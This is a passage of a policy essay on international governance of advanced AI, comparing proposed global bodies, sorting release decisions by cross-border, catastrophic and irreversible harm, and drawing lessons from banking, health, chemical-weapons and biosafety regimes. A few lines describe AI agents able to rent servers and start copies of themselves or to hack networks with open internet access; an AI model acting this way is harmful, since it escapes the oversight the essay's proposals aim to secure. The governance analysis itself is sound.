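Stauffacher would probably resist that last change. The plan applies the same rules to American, Chinese, European and open models, and Stauffacher expects this neutrality to make it "negotiable between rivals". A stricter rule for open weights would fall mainly on Chinese developers, who publish most of the strongest open-weight models. The stricter rule is still better for safety, but China would give up more than the United States and would want something in return.

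### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would judge governments instead of models. It would set minimum standards, check whether each country had adopted and enforced them, and certify the countries that had. Other countries could then refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, or to sell those countries advanced chips.

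Aviation already works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits each country's safety oversight. It doesn't have to punish anyone itself, because American officials can ban a country's airlines from flying to the United States if they find that the country falls short of ICAO standards.

To qualify for certification, a country might have to license three things:

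- the development and deployment of models trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations
- the companies that train large models
- data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips

The first figure is between a hundred and a thousand times lower than Stauffacher's, although Trager and colleagues expected regulators to adjust it. Their system therefore covers many more developers, but national officials would deal with those developers, and the international body would see much less of the developers' work.

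That division also protects secrets. If foreign inspectors examined every leading model, some might take what they learned back to their own countries. Under certification, American officials would inspect American companies and Chinese officials would inspect Chinese ones. A country without a capable regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, suggest that a few countries could start the system and use their trade rules to persuade others to join.

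Trade restrictions often fail because each country would rather leave them to others. Trager and colleagues suggest making them a condition of certification, so a country that kept trading freely with uncertified states would risk losing its own certification. They also cite the Financial Action Task Force, which uses similar methods against money laundering. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. This increase shows that countries changed their rules, but not how much money laundering they prevented, which is hard to measure.

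Certification suits aviation better than open weights. An airline flies every day, so banning it from an airport removes the danger. But a developer has to publish a model only once, and revoking the certificate of a country that wrongly approved the release won't bring the weights back. The threat of losing certification might make officials more careful next time, but a body that certifies countries would also need advance notice of the most dangerous releases.

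The trade rules have a related weakness. Once a model is public, a company in a certified country can use it to write software without telling anyone. A customs officer couldn't tell from the software which model the company had used.

### Four institutions and an online registry

Ho and colleagues describe four possible institutions:

- a scientific commission that looks for agreement on the risks
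- a governance organisation that sets standards and might monitor compliance
- a partnership that develops or buys advanced AI and shares access to it
- a joint laboratory for safety research

Only the governance organisation would make rules about other people's models. The commission could still supply the organisation with evidence, much as Stauffacher wants the UN panel to do. Separating the two jobs helps because scientists who only assess a danger face less pressure than officials who must also decide whether a company may release its product.

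Ho and colleagues recognise that such an organisation would find it hard to decide which systems to leave alone. Billions of people already use AI, and a model that was among the most advanced a year ago may now be widely available. They recommend concentrating on advanced systems with significant global risks, but don't offer a test for identifying them.

Bayer's *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* describes a narrower body, IAIGO, that would deal only with catastrophic risks from advanced AI. It would leave out privacy, bias and market regulation, on which countries disagree. The EU would start IAIGO, which would have a rapid-response unit able to meet within hours.

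IAIGO would enforce its rules through APIs, the connections that let other programs use a hosted model. High-risk models would appear on a central registry, and a company that broke the rules could lose its place there or its access keys. Bayer expects this to work because companies increasingly host powerful models instead of letting people download them. The approach is a poor fit for 2026 because a criminal running Kimi K3.1 Pro on a private server needs no access key. Bayer also concedes that closed systems and unregistered connections could escape the registry.

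| | Three-layer plan | IAIO | Governance organisation | IAIGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | States agree on the core, and a UN scientific panel reviews the threshold | A board drawn from leading AI states, other states, technical experts and civil society | Left open: governments alone or together with other groups | States, companies, researchers and civil society; states can veto basic standards but not technical enforcement |
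| What binds? | A treaty on extreme risks | National laws, backed by trade restrictions | Standards that states adopt, perhaps with monitoring | Conditions for staying on the registry |
| Open weights | Same threshold as hosted models | National regulators control the copying and export of weights | No separate rule | Largely outside the registry |
| Agents | No separate rule | No separate rule | No separate rule | No separate rule, but the body could cut off an agent that uses a registered model |

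The gap in the last row matters more now than when most of these authors wrote. Signé and Yee Amezaga argue in *Shaping global governance of AI agents* that agents strain existing approaches to governance. A harmless agent and one that can rent servers and start copies of itself may use the same model, so a threshold for models would treat both the same way.

The best parts of these proposals could be combined. National regulators could do most of the inspecting, as under the IAIO, and a small treaty could require notice and common tests for irreversible releases. The treaty could require approval only for the very few decisions where a national mistake might be catastrophic.

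### Six decisions sorted

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a debate about whether governments should regulate AI models or the ways people use them. A global body can choose its approach separately for each kind of decision by asking the three questions from the first section, about borders, catastrophe and reversibility.

The six decisions in the following exercise are invented for illustration. No treaty sorts decisions this way, and reasonable people could answer some of the questions differently. If the answer to all three questions is clearly yes, the decision needs common approval. If the only doubt is whether the harm could be catastrophic or could be reversed in time, the global body is notified and can arrange tests. States make all other decisions themselves.

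| Decision | Borders? | Catastrophe? | Irreversible in time? | Stays national | Notified | Common approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A firm uses AI to sort job applications | Sometimes | No | No | Everything | Nothing | None |
| A company sells a medical chatbot in 30 countries | Yes | No | Usually not | Safety approval and withdrawal | Serious faults, voluntarily | None |
| A university publishes a small translation model | Yes | No | Yes | Everything | Nothing | None |
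| A developer publishes a leading open-weight cyber model (**hard case**) | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Rules for hosting companies and users | The release and its test results | Only above an agreed level of danger |
| A provider gives vetted laboratories a strong biological model (**hard case**) | Yes | Yes | Partly | Choice of laboratories and their inspection | The vetting method and serious incidents | Perhaps the minimum vetting standard |
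| A company gives an agent broad power to act online (**hard case**) | Yes | Depends on the model and permissions | Sometimes | Ordinary agents | Dangerous combinations and serious incidents | The list of forbidden combinations |

A hiring tool may reject people unfairly, including applicants from abroad. That is a good reason for strict national law. An applicant can complain, a court can order the firm to stop, and no foreign government needs to be involved.

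The medical chatbot could kill people by recommending the wrong dose, and some might die before anyone noticed the fault. But each country's health regulator can decide whether to allow the chatbot, and can withdraw it, without waiting for the other 29. A shared report would help regulators act sooner. If the chatbot runs on a model with dangerous biological skills, the global body should review that model's release but still leave the medical product to health regulators.

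The fact that a release is irreversible isn't enough to justify international review. A university in Cusco might adapt an open-weight model to Quechua and publish the result, which nobody could recall or would have reason to. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports that the UN's scientific panel recommends such local adaptations as a way for countries to benefit from AI, and that they can be fairly cheap. Making the university wait for an international office would discourage this work. A small model can still be dangerous if trained for a dangerous task, so the exemption should depend on what the model can do as well as on its size.

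### The hard cases

People disagree about the answer that matters most for the cyber model, as they did over GLM-5.3. Waiting for agreement would let the release go ahead first.

Requiring notice before release is a reasonable response to that doubt. Suppose the developer had to give 60 days' warning and let two safety institutes from different countries run the same tests. If the model scored below a threshold set in advance, the developer could publish it. Above that threshold, the release would need common approval. The body should also have a deadline, because otherwise it could block a model by never finishing the tests.

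The level of capability at which a model needs approval would be a political choice as well as a technical one. If the level required proof that a model could black out several continents, no model would reach it until it was too late. If finding one serious software flaw were enough, models that help hospitals repair their systems would also need approval. A level in between might be the ability to break into many well-secured networks cheaply and without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra's results on AISI's hardest network suggest that an open-weight model with similar skills should at least come up for approval, even though AISI's set-up made the test easier than a real attack.

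The provider of a strong biological model hosts it and knows which laboratories use it, so it can withdraw their access. But it can't take back what a laboratory has already learned, and nobody can recall an organism that has escaped. Having few users lowers the risk, but the decision to deploy the model is still not fully reversible.

Having a global office approve each laboratory would be a bad idea, because a vaccine team might wait months and officials in rival countries could learn what it was working on. National authorities know more about their own laboratories and can inspect them. A common minimum standard for identity checks, security and monitoring would still be valuable, because a pandemic could start in the country with the weakest checks. Publishing the model's weights later would be a new decision for the provider, and the answer to all three questions would then be yes.

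Agents are the hardest to sort because companies may start thousands of them every day and change their permissions within minutes. No international body could approve each one, but it could adopt a short list of combinations of abilities and permissions, like those discussed earlier, that nobody may use without special precautions. States would put the list into national law, and companies would have to check their own agents against it.

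Under such a list, the German manufacturer whose agent updates scanners in Peru would remain under national rules. The harm crosses a border, but it is limited, and the two countries' medical regulators can deal with it. The list would have covered AISI's July test, even though no catastrophe was likely, because its agents combined strong hacking ability with open internet access and no safeguards. AISI would have had to restrict the agents' internet access or get its precautions approved before starting.

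## Would a narrow mandate stay narrow?

The sorting exercise leaves most AI policy to states, but it covers only what a global body would govern at first. Governments deciding whether to sign would also have to consider scope growth, which happens when a body's authority expands beyond the matters states created it to govern. A government might accept common tests for models that can hack into power stations, yet refuse to join if the same officials could, ten years later, review the chatbots its cities use to administer benefits.

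### Why it might grow

A city's chatbot and a criminal's hacking tool may run on the same model, so any condition on the model's release can affect both. The body could therefore change medical practice without claiming any authority over medicine. If it makes a developer train a model to refuse detailed questions about viruses, a medical chatbot built on that model may refuse a doctor's question, even if thirty national regulators have approved the chatbot.

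Nabil argues in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* that the dangers of AI are also harder to define than those of nuclear technology. China, Russia and the United States broadly agree that the spread of nuclear weapons is harmful, while experts still dispute the long-term risks of AI. Even a non-binding UN resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, a much narrower subject, drew five votes against and eight abstentions. Nabil therefore opposes a global AI agency without a specific mandate and would rather have existing UN agencies each handle AI in their own field. Countries might agree more easily on a loosely worded mandate, but an agency could then interpret it more broadly than they intended.

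Risk depends on safeguards and users as well as on the model. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards, so a body that examined only the model couldn't tell them apart. It would also have to examine how Anthropic vets the organisations that get Mythos, then whether the vetting works, and perhaps eventually what those organisations do with it. Each step is a reasonable extension of the previous one, but the last would have international officials inspecting a laboratory's daily work.

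Any compute threshold becomes less effective as the compute needed to train a given model falls. At the estimated rate of a tenfold fall every two years, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train in 2026 would take 10²⁴ in 2030. A university could do that in about four months with a hundred advanced chips. A body that lowers its threshold to keep up will end up supervising universities. If it leaves the threshold unchanged, it will miss dangerous models trained with less compute and cover more ordinary ones as companies spend more on training.

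Cumulative risk creates similar pressure, because a body that reviews only large releases can't stop the risk from many small ones adding up. The obvious remedy is to review small releases too, which would require the university in Cusco to explain how much its Quechua model adds to the worldwide risk.

Officials also have reason to ask for more authority after every failure. The public will blame them for a disaster caused by a model outside their remit, but hardly anyone will notice a useful model they delayed. They could take each of these steps in good faith.

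### Banks

Stauffacher offers bank regulation as evidence that governments can resist such pressure, saying that after 2008 the world "identified the systemic tier and governed just that". The top tier has stayed small, but Stauffacher is wrong that governments regulated nothing else together.

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, writes the main international standards for banks. Its *Scope and definitions* applies them to every internationally active bank. Banks whose failure could endanger the world economy, known as global systemically important banks, face additional requirements. According to the Financial Stability Board's *2025 list of global systemically important banks*, these include extra capital to absorb losses, plans for winding the bank down, and closer supervision.

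The Basel Committee's *Highlights of the Basel III monitoring exercise as of 30 June 2025* covers 101 large internationally active banks, of which only 29 are in the top tier. The common standards also apply to the other 72. The committee's basic principles of supervision apply to all banks in all countries, according to the Financial Stability Institute (FSI) paper *Simple, resilient and proportional*. FSI's *Basel Framework* (2019) notes that some countries also choose to apply some or all of the detailed standards to purely domestic banks.

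The Basel Committee's range of subjects has grown too. BIS's *History of the Basel Committee* traces the committee to 1974, when the failure of a German bank, Herstatt, disturbed markets in other countries. Its first aim was to ensure no international bank escaped supervision. In 1988 it set minimum capital requirements to cover the risk that borrowers wouldn't repay, and in 1996 it extended them to the risk of falling market prices. After the 2008 crisis it added limits on borrowing and requirements for ready cash, and its standards now include a chapter on cryptoassets. The committee mostly expanded after a crisis or the discovery of a gap, and an AI body would probably expand in the same way.

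The top tier behaved differently. The first list, in 2011, had 29 banks, and so does the latest, which 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026) reports is unchanged from 2025. The scoring method helps to explain this. For each bank, supervisors calculate its share of the total for a large sample of banks in five categories:

- size
- cross-border activity
- links with other financial firms
- how hard the bank would be to replace
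- complexity

A bank whose average share exceeds 1.3% goes on the list. Because the shares can't add up to more than 100%, at most 76 banks could qualify by score, however much banking grows. Supervisors may add others by judgement, but the Basel Committee expects such cases to be rare.

A similar score for AI developers would keep the list short, but it would work badly for AI because a model that could help someone start a pandemic is just as dangerous if hardly anyone uses it, whereas a bank's failure matters more when the bank makes up more of the financial system.

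Governments also resisted some of the committee's expansion. The committee made its framework for disclosing climate risks voluntary after pressure from the United States, according to ESG Today's *Basel Committee Releases Voluntary Framework for Banks’ Disclosure of Climate Risks*. Forvis Mazars' *Basel III* describes new American proposals that would require fewer banks to use one method of calculating risk than a 2023 plan would have. The committee's standards have no legal force until a country adopts them, so each government can limit how they apply at home.

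### Diseases

The International Health Regulations expanded much more abruptly. The version that members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted in 1969 covered six diseases, and by 1981 they had cut the list to cholera, plague and yellow fever. The regulations did not require a government that discovered a dangerous new disease to tell anyone. In 2003 SARS, a previously unknown lung disease that was not on the list, spread from China to more than two dozen countries.

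In 2005, WHO members replaced the short list with a test that can apply to any health event, including a chemical or radioactive leak. Officials ask four questions:

1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

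If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. A few diseases, including smallpox, always require notice. Fidler (2005), in *From International Sanitary Conventions to Global Health Security*, ranked the new regulations among the most far-reaching changes to international public health law since the mid-nineteenth century.

WHO's power to give orders hardly grew. It can declare an emergency and recommend measures, but the regulations define those recommendations as non-binding advice, and they lapse after three months unless WHO renews them. Governments have to report many more events than before, but they still decide whether to close their schools.

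Even so, the wider scope caused alarm, and in July 2025 the United States rejected a further set of amendments. The US health department's statement, *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), says that they would let WHO order lockdowns worldwide. That is incorrect, because WHO's recommendations are still only advice. The secretary of state's complaint that the wording was "vague and broad" deserves more attention, because governments that can't tell where a body's authority ends may refuse even its harmless proposals. Under the regulations, each state can reject amendments within a fixed period, so the United States could avoid being bound by the changes without stopping other countries from adopting them.

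### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, avoids the weakness of a short list by separating what it bans from what inspectors routinely check. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless someone holds it for a permitted use, such as medicine or industry, in a type and amount suited to that use. Three lists of chemicals, called schedules, guide inspections. The schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", according to the treaty text reproduced by the Parliament of Canada.

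*Fundamental Provisions*, from India's National Authority CWC, explains that negotiators chose the listed chemicals for their toxicity, their history as weapons and their commercial usefulness. Inspectors can also visit some plants that make unlisted organic chemicals.

The Soviet Union developed the nerve agents known as novichoks before the treaty took effect, but they weren't on the lists when someone used one against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England in 2018. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding them. Russia objected at first but agreed after other countries accepted the additions it had proposed, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*. Members approved the additions in November 2019, and they took effect in June 2020, more than two years after the attack (OPCW, 2019). They were the first additions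 since 1997, Chemistry World reports. UNIDIR's *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (2022) still describes the agreement as an important example of cooperation while members were accusing one another of breaking the treaty.

The delay would have mattered more if the ban had depended on the lists. Using a novichok as a weapon was illegal from the start, and the update changed only what governments had to declare and what inspectors could routinely check.

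A similar division for AI would combine a general duty not to create a catastrophic risk with a short list of models that need testing. But a ban based on purpose wouldn't catch most dangerous releases, because developers usually publish models for legitimate reasons. The duty would have to depend on the harm a careful developer could foresee, and people would argue about that more than they would about the purpose of a nerve agent stockpile.

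The lists changed once in 22 years, but the organisation that runs the inspections gained new powers. In June 2018, its members voted 82 to 24 to let its staff identify who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria. Previously, the staff could establish only whether an attack had taken place. Russia opposed the change but could not block it, because the vote needed only a two-thirds majority. A treaty can therefore keep a short list of subjects while the inspecting body gains stronger powers over them.

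### Living modified organisms

The Cartagena Protocol, adopted in 2000, covers living things with new combinations of genes made by modern biotechnology, such as modified seeds. Before the first shipment of an organism intended for release into the environment, the importing country must receive notice and information about the risks. It has 270 days to decide, and its silence doesn't count as consent.

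Countries that export grain insisted on an exception for crops intended for food, animal feed or processing, which make up most of the trade. These crops go through a lighter procedure, in which a government that approves one for domestic use tells the others through a shared database. The consent procedure also excludes organisms in transit and those that stay in closed laboratories.

The protocol's scope has hardly changed since. In 2010 members agreed on a separate treaty about liability for damage, but it binds only countries that join it. Members can widen the protocol's scope, but they can also narrow it by exempting organisms that are unlikely to do harm.

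The protocol shows that governments can keep a detailed limit on a mandate for decades when powerful exporters want that limit. The drawback is that most of the trade never goes through the consent procedure. Its country-by-country approach wouldn't work for model weights, because a developer can't publish them only in the countries that agree.

### Where scope grew and where it didn't

The two regimes whose mandates widened most, those for banks and diseases, had little power to make governments act on the added subjects. Where officials could inspect a factory or hold up a shipment, governments closely guarded the limits of the mandate. The 2018 vote on chemical attacks is a partial exception, though the power it added, to name attackers, is much weaker than the power to punish them.

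The four cases suggest that a body's powers would expand at different speeds. Its advice and reporting duties could spread to ordinary AI fairly quickly, while its power to block a release might stay so narrow that it became outdated. But four cases can't establish a general rule, and none of these regimes governed a technology with as many uses as AI.

### Legal limits

States can write limits into the treaty that creates the body:

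| Limit | How it would work for AI | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Closed list of powers | The treaty names each power, such as requiring tests, and rules out all others | Judges may decide that a listed power implies an unlisted one |
| Subsidiarity | The body acts only when states can't deal with the problem well enough alone | Almost any risk that crosses borders may pass |
| Proportionality | The body must use the least restrictive measure that works | Judges may leave technical choices to the experts |
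| Expiry dates | A rule lapses after two years unless states renew it | Renewal may become routine |
| State approval for new categories | Experts can't add a subject, such as mass persuasion, by themselves | A few governments may block an urgent change |
| Judicial review | A state or developer can ask a court to cancel a decision | The court may rule too late |

The International Court of Justice has both widened and narrowed what international organisations can do. In 1949 it held that the UN could claim compensation for harm to its staff because the UN needed that power to do its work, although the UN Charter doesn't mention it. A treaty would have to rule out such implied powers expressly to limit an organisation to the powers it lists. In 1996 the court refused to answer WHO's question about whether using nuclear weapons would be illegal. It reasoned that WHO could deal with the weapons'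 effects on health, but that the legality of using them was outside WHO's work.

The European Union is a harder test because its court can strike down laws that exceed the EU's powers. In 1998 the EU banned almost all tobacco advertising and sponsorship. Its treaty let it align national laws to improve trade within the single market, but not to protect public health. Germany, which had been outvoted, argued that the ban was really a health law.

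In October 2000 the European Court of Justice annulled the whole tobacco advertising directive. A common rule on newspaper advertising might help trade, because newspapers cross borders, but the court couldn't see how a ban on tobacco advertising on posters, parasols and hotel ashtrays would. It held that the EU's power to improve the single market was not a general power to regulate it.

The EU then passed a narrower ban that covered the press, radio, the internet and sponsorship with cross-border effects. Germany sued again and lost in 2006, even though the ban covered local newspapers that rarely leave their region. The court also upheld rules on cigarette warnings in 2002, limits on mobile roaming charges in 2010 and a ban on menthol cigarettes in 2016. Legislators had learned to explain how each law helped the market. The legal scholar Stephen Weatherill has called the case law a "drafting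 guide" for them.

Subsidiarity has been weaker still, since the court has apparently never cancelled an EU law for breaching it alone. Specific exclusions have worked better. The EU's treaty excludes pay from the EU's powers over working conditions. In November 2025 the court cancelled two provisions of a minimum wage law because they interfered directly with how countries set pay, but it upheld the rest.

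An AI body limited to rules that "reduce catastrophic risk" would have much the same freedom as EU legislators had with the single market. Its lawyers could connect nearly any rule to a catastrophe by pointing to the general-purpose model underlying the regulated product. The treaty should therefore name what the body may not regulate, such as hiring, school software and public benefits, and require the body to show how each rule would reduce a listed danger. These exclusions would stop the body from writing rules for a benefits chatbot, though its rules for models could still affect the chatbot.

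Judicial review would also have to be fast. The tobacco judgment came more than two years after the directive, and an AI model may be obsolete by then. Courts sometimes suspend a disputed decision until they can rule, but if a court suspended a ban on publishing weights, the developer could publish them the next day and no later ruling could undo that. A strict deadline of perhaps 60 days for the court to rule would protect the developer without making the ruling pointless.

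### When the mandate is too narrow

Governments that focus on keeping a body's scope from growing may create one that can't respond to a new danger. SARS showed that this can happen with a closed list of diseases. Most of the proposals in the previous section have no separate rule for AI agents, so a treaty copied from them would already have a serious gap. The literature review *International AI Institutions* covers 49 proposals for new bodies but leaves open what rules should govern changes to their mandates.

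The main kinds of scope rule make different mistakes:

| Scope rule | Example | What it misses | What it covers unnecessarily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | Three diseases before 2005 | Anything new | Old items that no longer matter |
| Fixed number | 10²⁶ training operations | Small, efficient models with dangerous skills | Harmless models, as training runs grow |
| Share or ranking | The score for important banks | Dangerous models outside the top group | Leading models that are safe |
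| General test of effects | The 2005 health regulations | Dangers that officials misjudge | Ordinary matters that officials consider serious |

A fixed list is easiest for a judge to enforce, and a general test adapts best. An adjustable threshold falls between them, but only if the treaty limits who can adjust it and how far. For example, under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, a large majority of members can tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers, and the change binds every member. But adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

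For AI, a scientific panel could likewise update the tests for hacking ability, while states would decide whether to add a new kind of danger. That would keep experts from extending a treaty about pandemics and power stations to misinformation. But waiting for ratification could be dangerous if a developer was about to publish weights with an ability nobody had foreseen. The treaty could let the body cover such an ability for six months, and longer only if states approved. The delay would hurt people who need the model, but they would get it after six months if states didn't act.

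The body would also need a rule for disputes about individual models. When supervisors disagree about a bank's score, the Basel Committee asks for stronger justification from a home supervisor that wants to reduce the bank's extra requirement or a foreign authority that wants to increase it. Under a similar rule for AI, China would need better evidence to exempt a Chinese model, and the United States would need better evidence to restrict one. This would make it harder for either government to use safety as an excuse for helping its own companies.

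Even a fixed threshold can cover more models over time. In 2026, few models can break into a well-secured network without help. If dozens can do it by 2028, a body that must approve each open-weight release above that level will have dozens of cases under the same mandate. The body could require only notice for models that add nothing to what people can already download, and keep approval for those that are more capable, much cheaper to run or dangerous in a new way. This would bring back some of the moving-baseline problem in DeepSeek's policy, so the body would still need a fixed danger level above which every release requires approval.

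## Can the arrangement work if a leading country stays out?

A treaty binds only the states that join it. If the United States signed and China didn't, a Chinese company could still publish the kind of model weights that American developers had to keep private. A hospital in Peru would then face much the same danger as if nobody had signed, even if Peru itself was a member.

Economists call this a weakest-link problem. In 1983, Jack Hirshleifer described a round island where each family builds the stretch of sea wall in front of its own land. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so a family with a high wall still gets flooded if its neighbour builds a low one. Similarly, if four companies keep their dangerous models private and a fifth openly releases an equally capable one, criminals can download it.

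Physicists ran into this problem in 1939, when Leo Szilard asked colleagues to keep quiet about experiments suggesting that a chain reaction in uranium was possible. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published its results anyway, and Szilard and Enrico Fermi then published theirs. Within days of the Paris group's April paper, two German scientists wrote to their country's military about nuclear explosives.

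A country outside the agreement can undo the members' restraint only if its developers can match the models that members withhold. If the best outside developer needs six months to match a withheld model, the restraint still gives defenders six months to prepare. A country with no strong developers can stay out without doing much harm.

Few countries have leading AI developers. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a count of 59 significant AI models from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and one each from France and Britain. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so China's absence would do the most immediate damage. If the United States stayed out, members would lack its help in controlling download sites, cloud companies and chips.

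### The unilateralist's curse

A developer can make a dangerous release without being reckless. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg imagine scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Publishing might help people develop defences, but it might also help someone make a weapon. Most of the scientists think publishing is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference. Soon the details are widely known.

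All the scientists meant well, but each had to estimate the value of publishing, and estimates contain errors. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member effectively decides for everyone. The group therefore acts too often, and adding members makes this worse.

Suppose five developers have each built the same dangerous model, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The chance of at least one release is therefore

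**1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%**

With ten developers, it would be 65%.

Real developers' judgments aren't independent, because they read the same research and often use the same tests. If all five relied entirely on one test that was wrong 10% of the time, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance of a release would fall to 10%. If they relied on that test half the time and judged independently the other half, it would be about 25%.

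Correlation alone doesn't make any developer more accurate. An average of 0.5 out of five developers make the mistake whether they use separate tests or the same one, but with a single test they all make it together. That is better for open weights because the first release causes most of the damage, but it also leaves no developer to notice what the test missed.

Shared evidence can also improve each developer's judgment. If the developers saw one another's results and their individual error rates fell from 10% to 2%, the chance of a release would be just under 10% even if their remaining errors were independent. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that people in this position talk to one another first or defer to the group. A developer that is the only one to think a release is safe should treat the others' restraint as evidence that it may be wrong. Commercial pressure makes that harder,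 since the developer that publishes first may gain the most customers.

The same arithmetic applies in reverse if any one party can veto a release. The table assumes that each of five judges has an independent 10% chance of misjudging a model, whether the model is safe or dangerous.

| Who decides | Chance that a dangerous model gets out | Chance that a safe model is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five can release it | 41% | 0.001% |
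| A majority must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Any one of the five can veto it | 0.001% | 41% |

A majority vote does far better than either extreme, but governments are unlikely to judge so independently. If three allies always voted together, their shared opinion would decide every case. A government might also be tempted to veto a release to protect its own companies from a free competitor. Governments can correct a wrongful veto later, unlike a wrongful release, but the veto would still harm a security team that needed the model in the meantime.

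### Why would a country join?

Fear of misuse is the incentive governments share most widely, but they don't feel it equally. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing could stop its companies from publishing weights, and that its inaction means it found the risk of models such as Kimi K3 acceptable. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change Beijing's judgement, because identity checks and surveillance make it hard to organise large numbers of people online in China. Cyberattacks on Chinese interests might change it.

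In July 2026, Mark Witzke, a scholar of US–China technology policy quoted by Shen (2026), expected that China might find open models too dangerous to release once their risks approached those of Anthropic's Mythos. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since matched Mythos 5 on AISI's new cyber ranges. Beijing allowed the model's weights to be released, and its draft export rules would give new open releases an automatic licence. So far, then, fear of these risks hasn't been strong enough to make China restrict open releases. It might take a serious attack on a Chinese hospital or power company before Beijing agrees to a treaty.

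Market access gives members a more practical form of pressure. A developer that gives its weights away may still want paying customers for its hosted service, and members could admit that service only if the developer gave notice of its releases. Losing access would matter less to a company that earned most of its money at home. Excluding a service would also leave members with higher prices or fewer choices, which they may not accept for long.

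Shared evaluations could attract smaller countries. Peru has no institute that could run AISI's network tests, but as a member it could receive the results before a model's weights were released. Members should still share software fixes with all countries, including non-members, because a hospital's patients don't choose whether their government joins. Confidential test results and help interpreting them would be more suitable rewards for membership than fixes.

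China probably wants access to technology most. Webster notes that Chinese companies have too few chips to easily serve users and train new models at the same time, which is one reason to publish weights and let others run them. Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times, expected the United States to refuse to ease any export controls, and expected the September talks to produce only "a handful of toothless risk management clauses".

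American policy has since moved further from such a trade. In the week of the presidents' November meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). More chips might persuade China to accept limits on releases, but they would also help it train the models the limits were meant to cover.

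Hedlin suggests sharing safety methods instead, as the United States shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. American researchers would develop ways to remove dangerous abilities from open models, or safeguards that users can't easily strip out, and give them to China. This would help even without a treaty, although nobody has yet shown that such safeguards can withstand a skilled attacker.

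Hedlin also wants the US government to spend tens of billions of dollars encouraging American companies to build leading open-weight models. If the US and China both published such models, they would be making comparable promises when they agreed to limits, and China would have less reason to suspect an attempt to cripple its industry. That may be good diplomacy, but it would mean releasing additional powerful models now to help reach an agreement that might never happen.

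### The nuclear bargain

Stauffacher reports that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, belong to none of the major international AI governance initiatives. Stauffacher predicts that they will reject binding rules if the countries that already have the technology seem to be "pulling up the ladder behind them" by restricting access. The proposed solution is modeled on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970.

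The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and let the IAEA check that they aren't diverting nuclear material. In return, Article IV confirms their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge, with special attention to developing countries. Under Article VI, members must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

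Many poorer states think they kept their side of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and received too little in return. More than fifty years after the treaty took effect, its five recognized nuclear powers still have thousands of warheads, while Africa's only working nuclear power station is in South Africa. Article IV sets no budget, and the IAEA pays for most of its technical help from voluntary contributions. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, exporting countries formed a group to tighten their controls. In 2008 that group exempted India, which had never joined the NPT, from its main restriction on nuclear trade. To some treaty members, this looked like a reward for staying out.

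Some of these complaints have other explanations. Nuclear power stations are expensive, and many governments would not have built them whatever the treaty said. But an AI agreement could avoid repeating the more obvious mistakes by attaching a sum of money and a date to each promise, and by not giving non-members the same benefits on easier terms.

Stauffacher suggests three kinds of access: help in adapting open models to local needs, shared regional computing centres, and public funding for open models that any country can use. Apertus, a Swiss model whose developers published its training data and methods along with its weights, is the example of the third. Keeping these promises would cost far less than building a nuclear power station, so rich countries would have less excuse for breaking them.

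Offering open models in exchange for accepting limits on open models creates a tension, but it is manageable if the limits cover only models with specified dangerous abilities. Peru, for example, could still get open models for teaching, farming and translation, while its security teams got hosted access to the restricted ones. If negotiators set the limit low enough to cover most useful models, they would have little left to offer.

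The NPT also gives some hope that a treaty can work without full membership. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, but the great majority of states still have no nuclear weapons. Each absence from an AI treaty would be more damaging, though, because a developer that publishes weights outside the treaty gives them to everyone, while a country that builds a bomb outside the NPT normally keeps it.

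### Would limits make countries more dependent?

Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to build leading models, and that many can't afford to rely entirely on closed ones. They will build on whatever open models they can get. Chinese models accounted for 41% of Hugging Face downloads over the past year, and developers have made more than 200,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. If the United States alone restricted open releases, those users would probably turn to Chinese models, and the world would be no safer.

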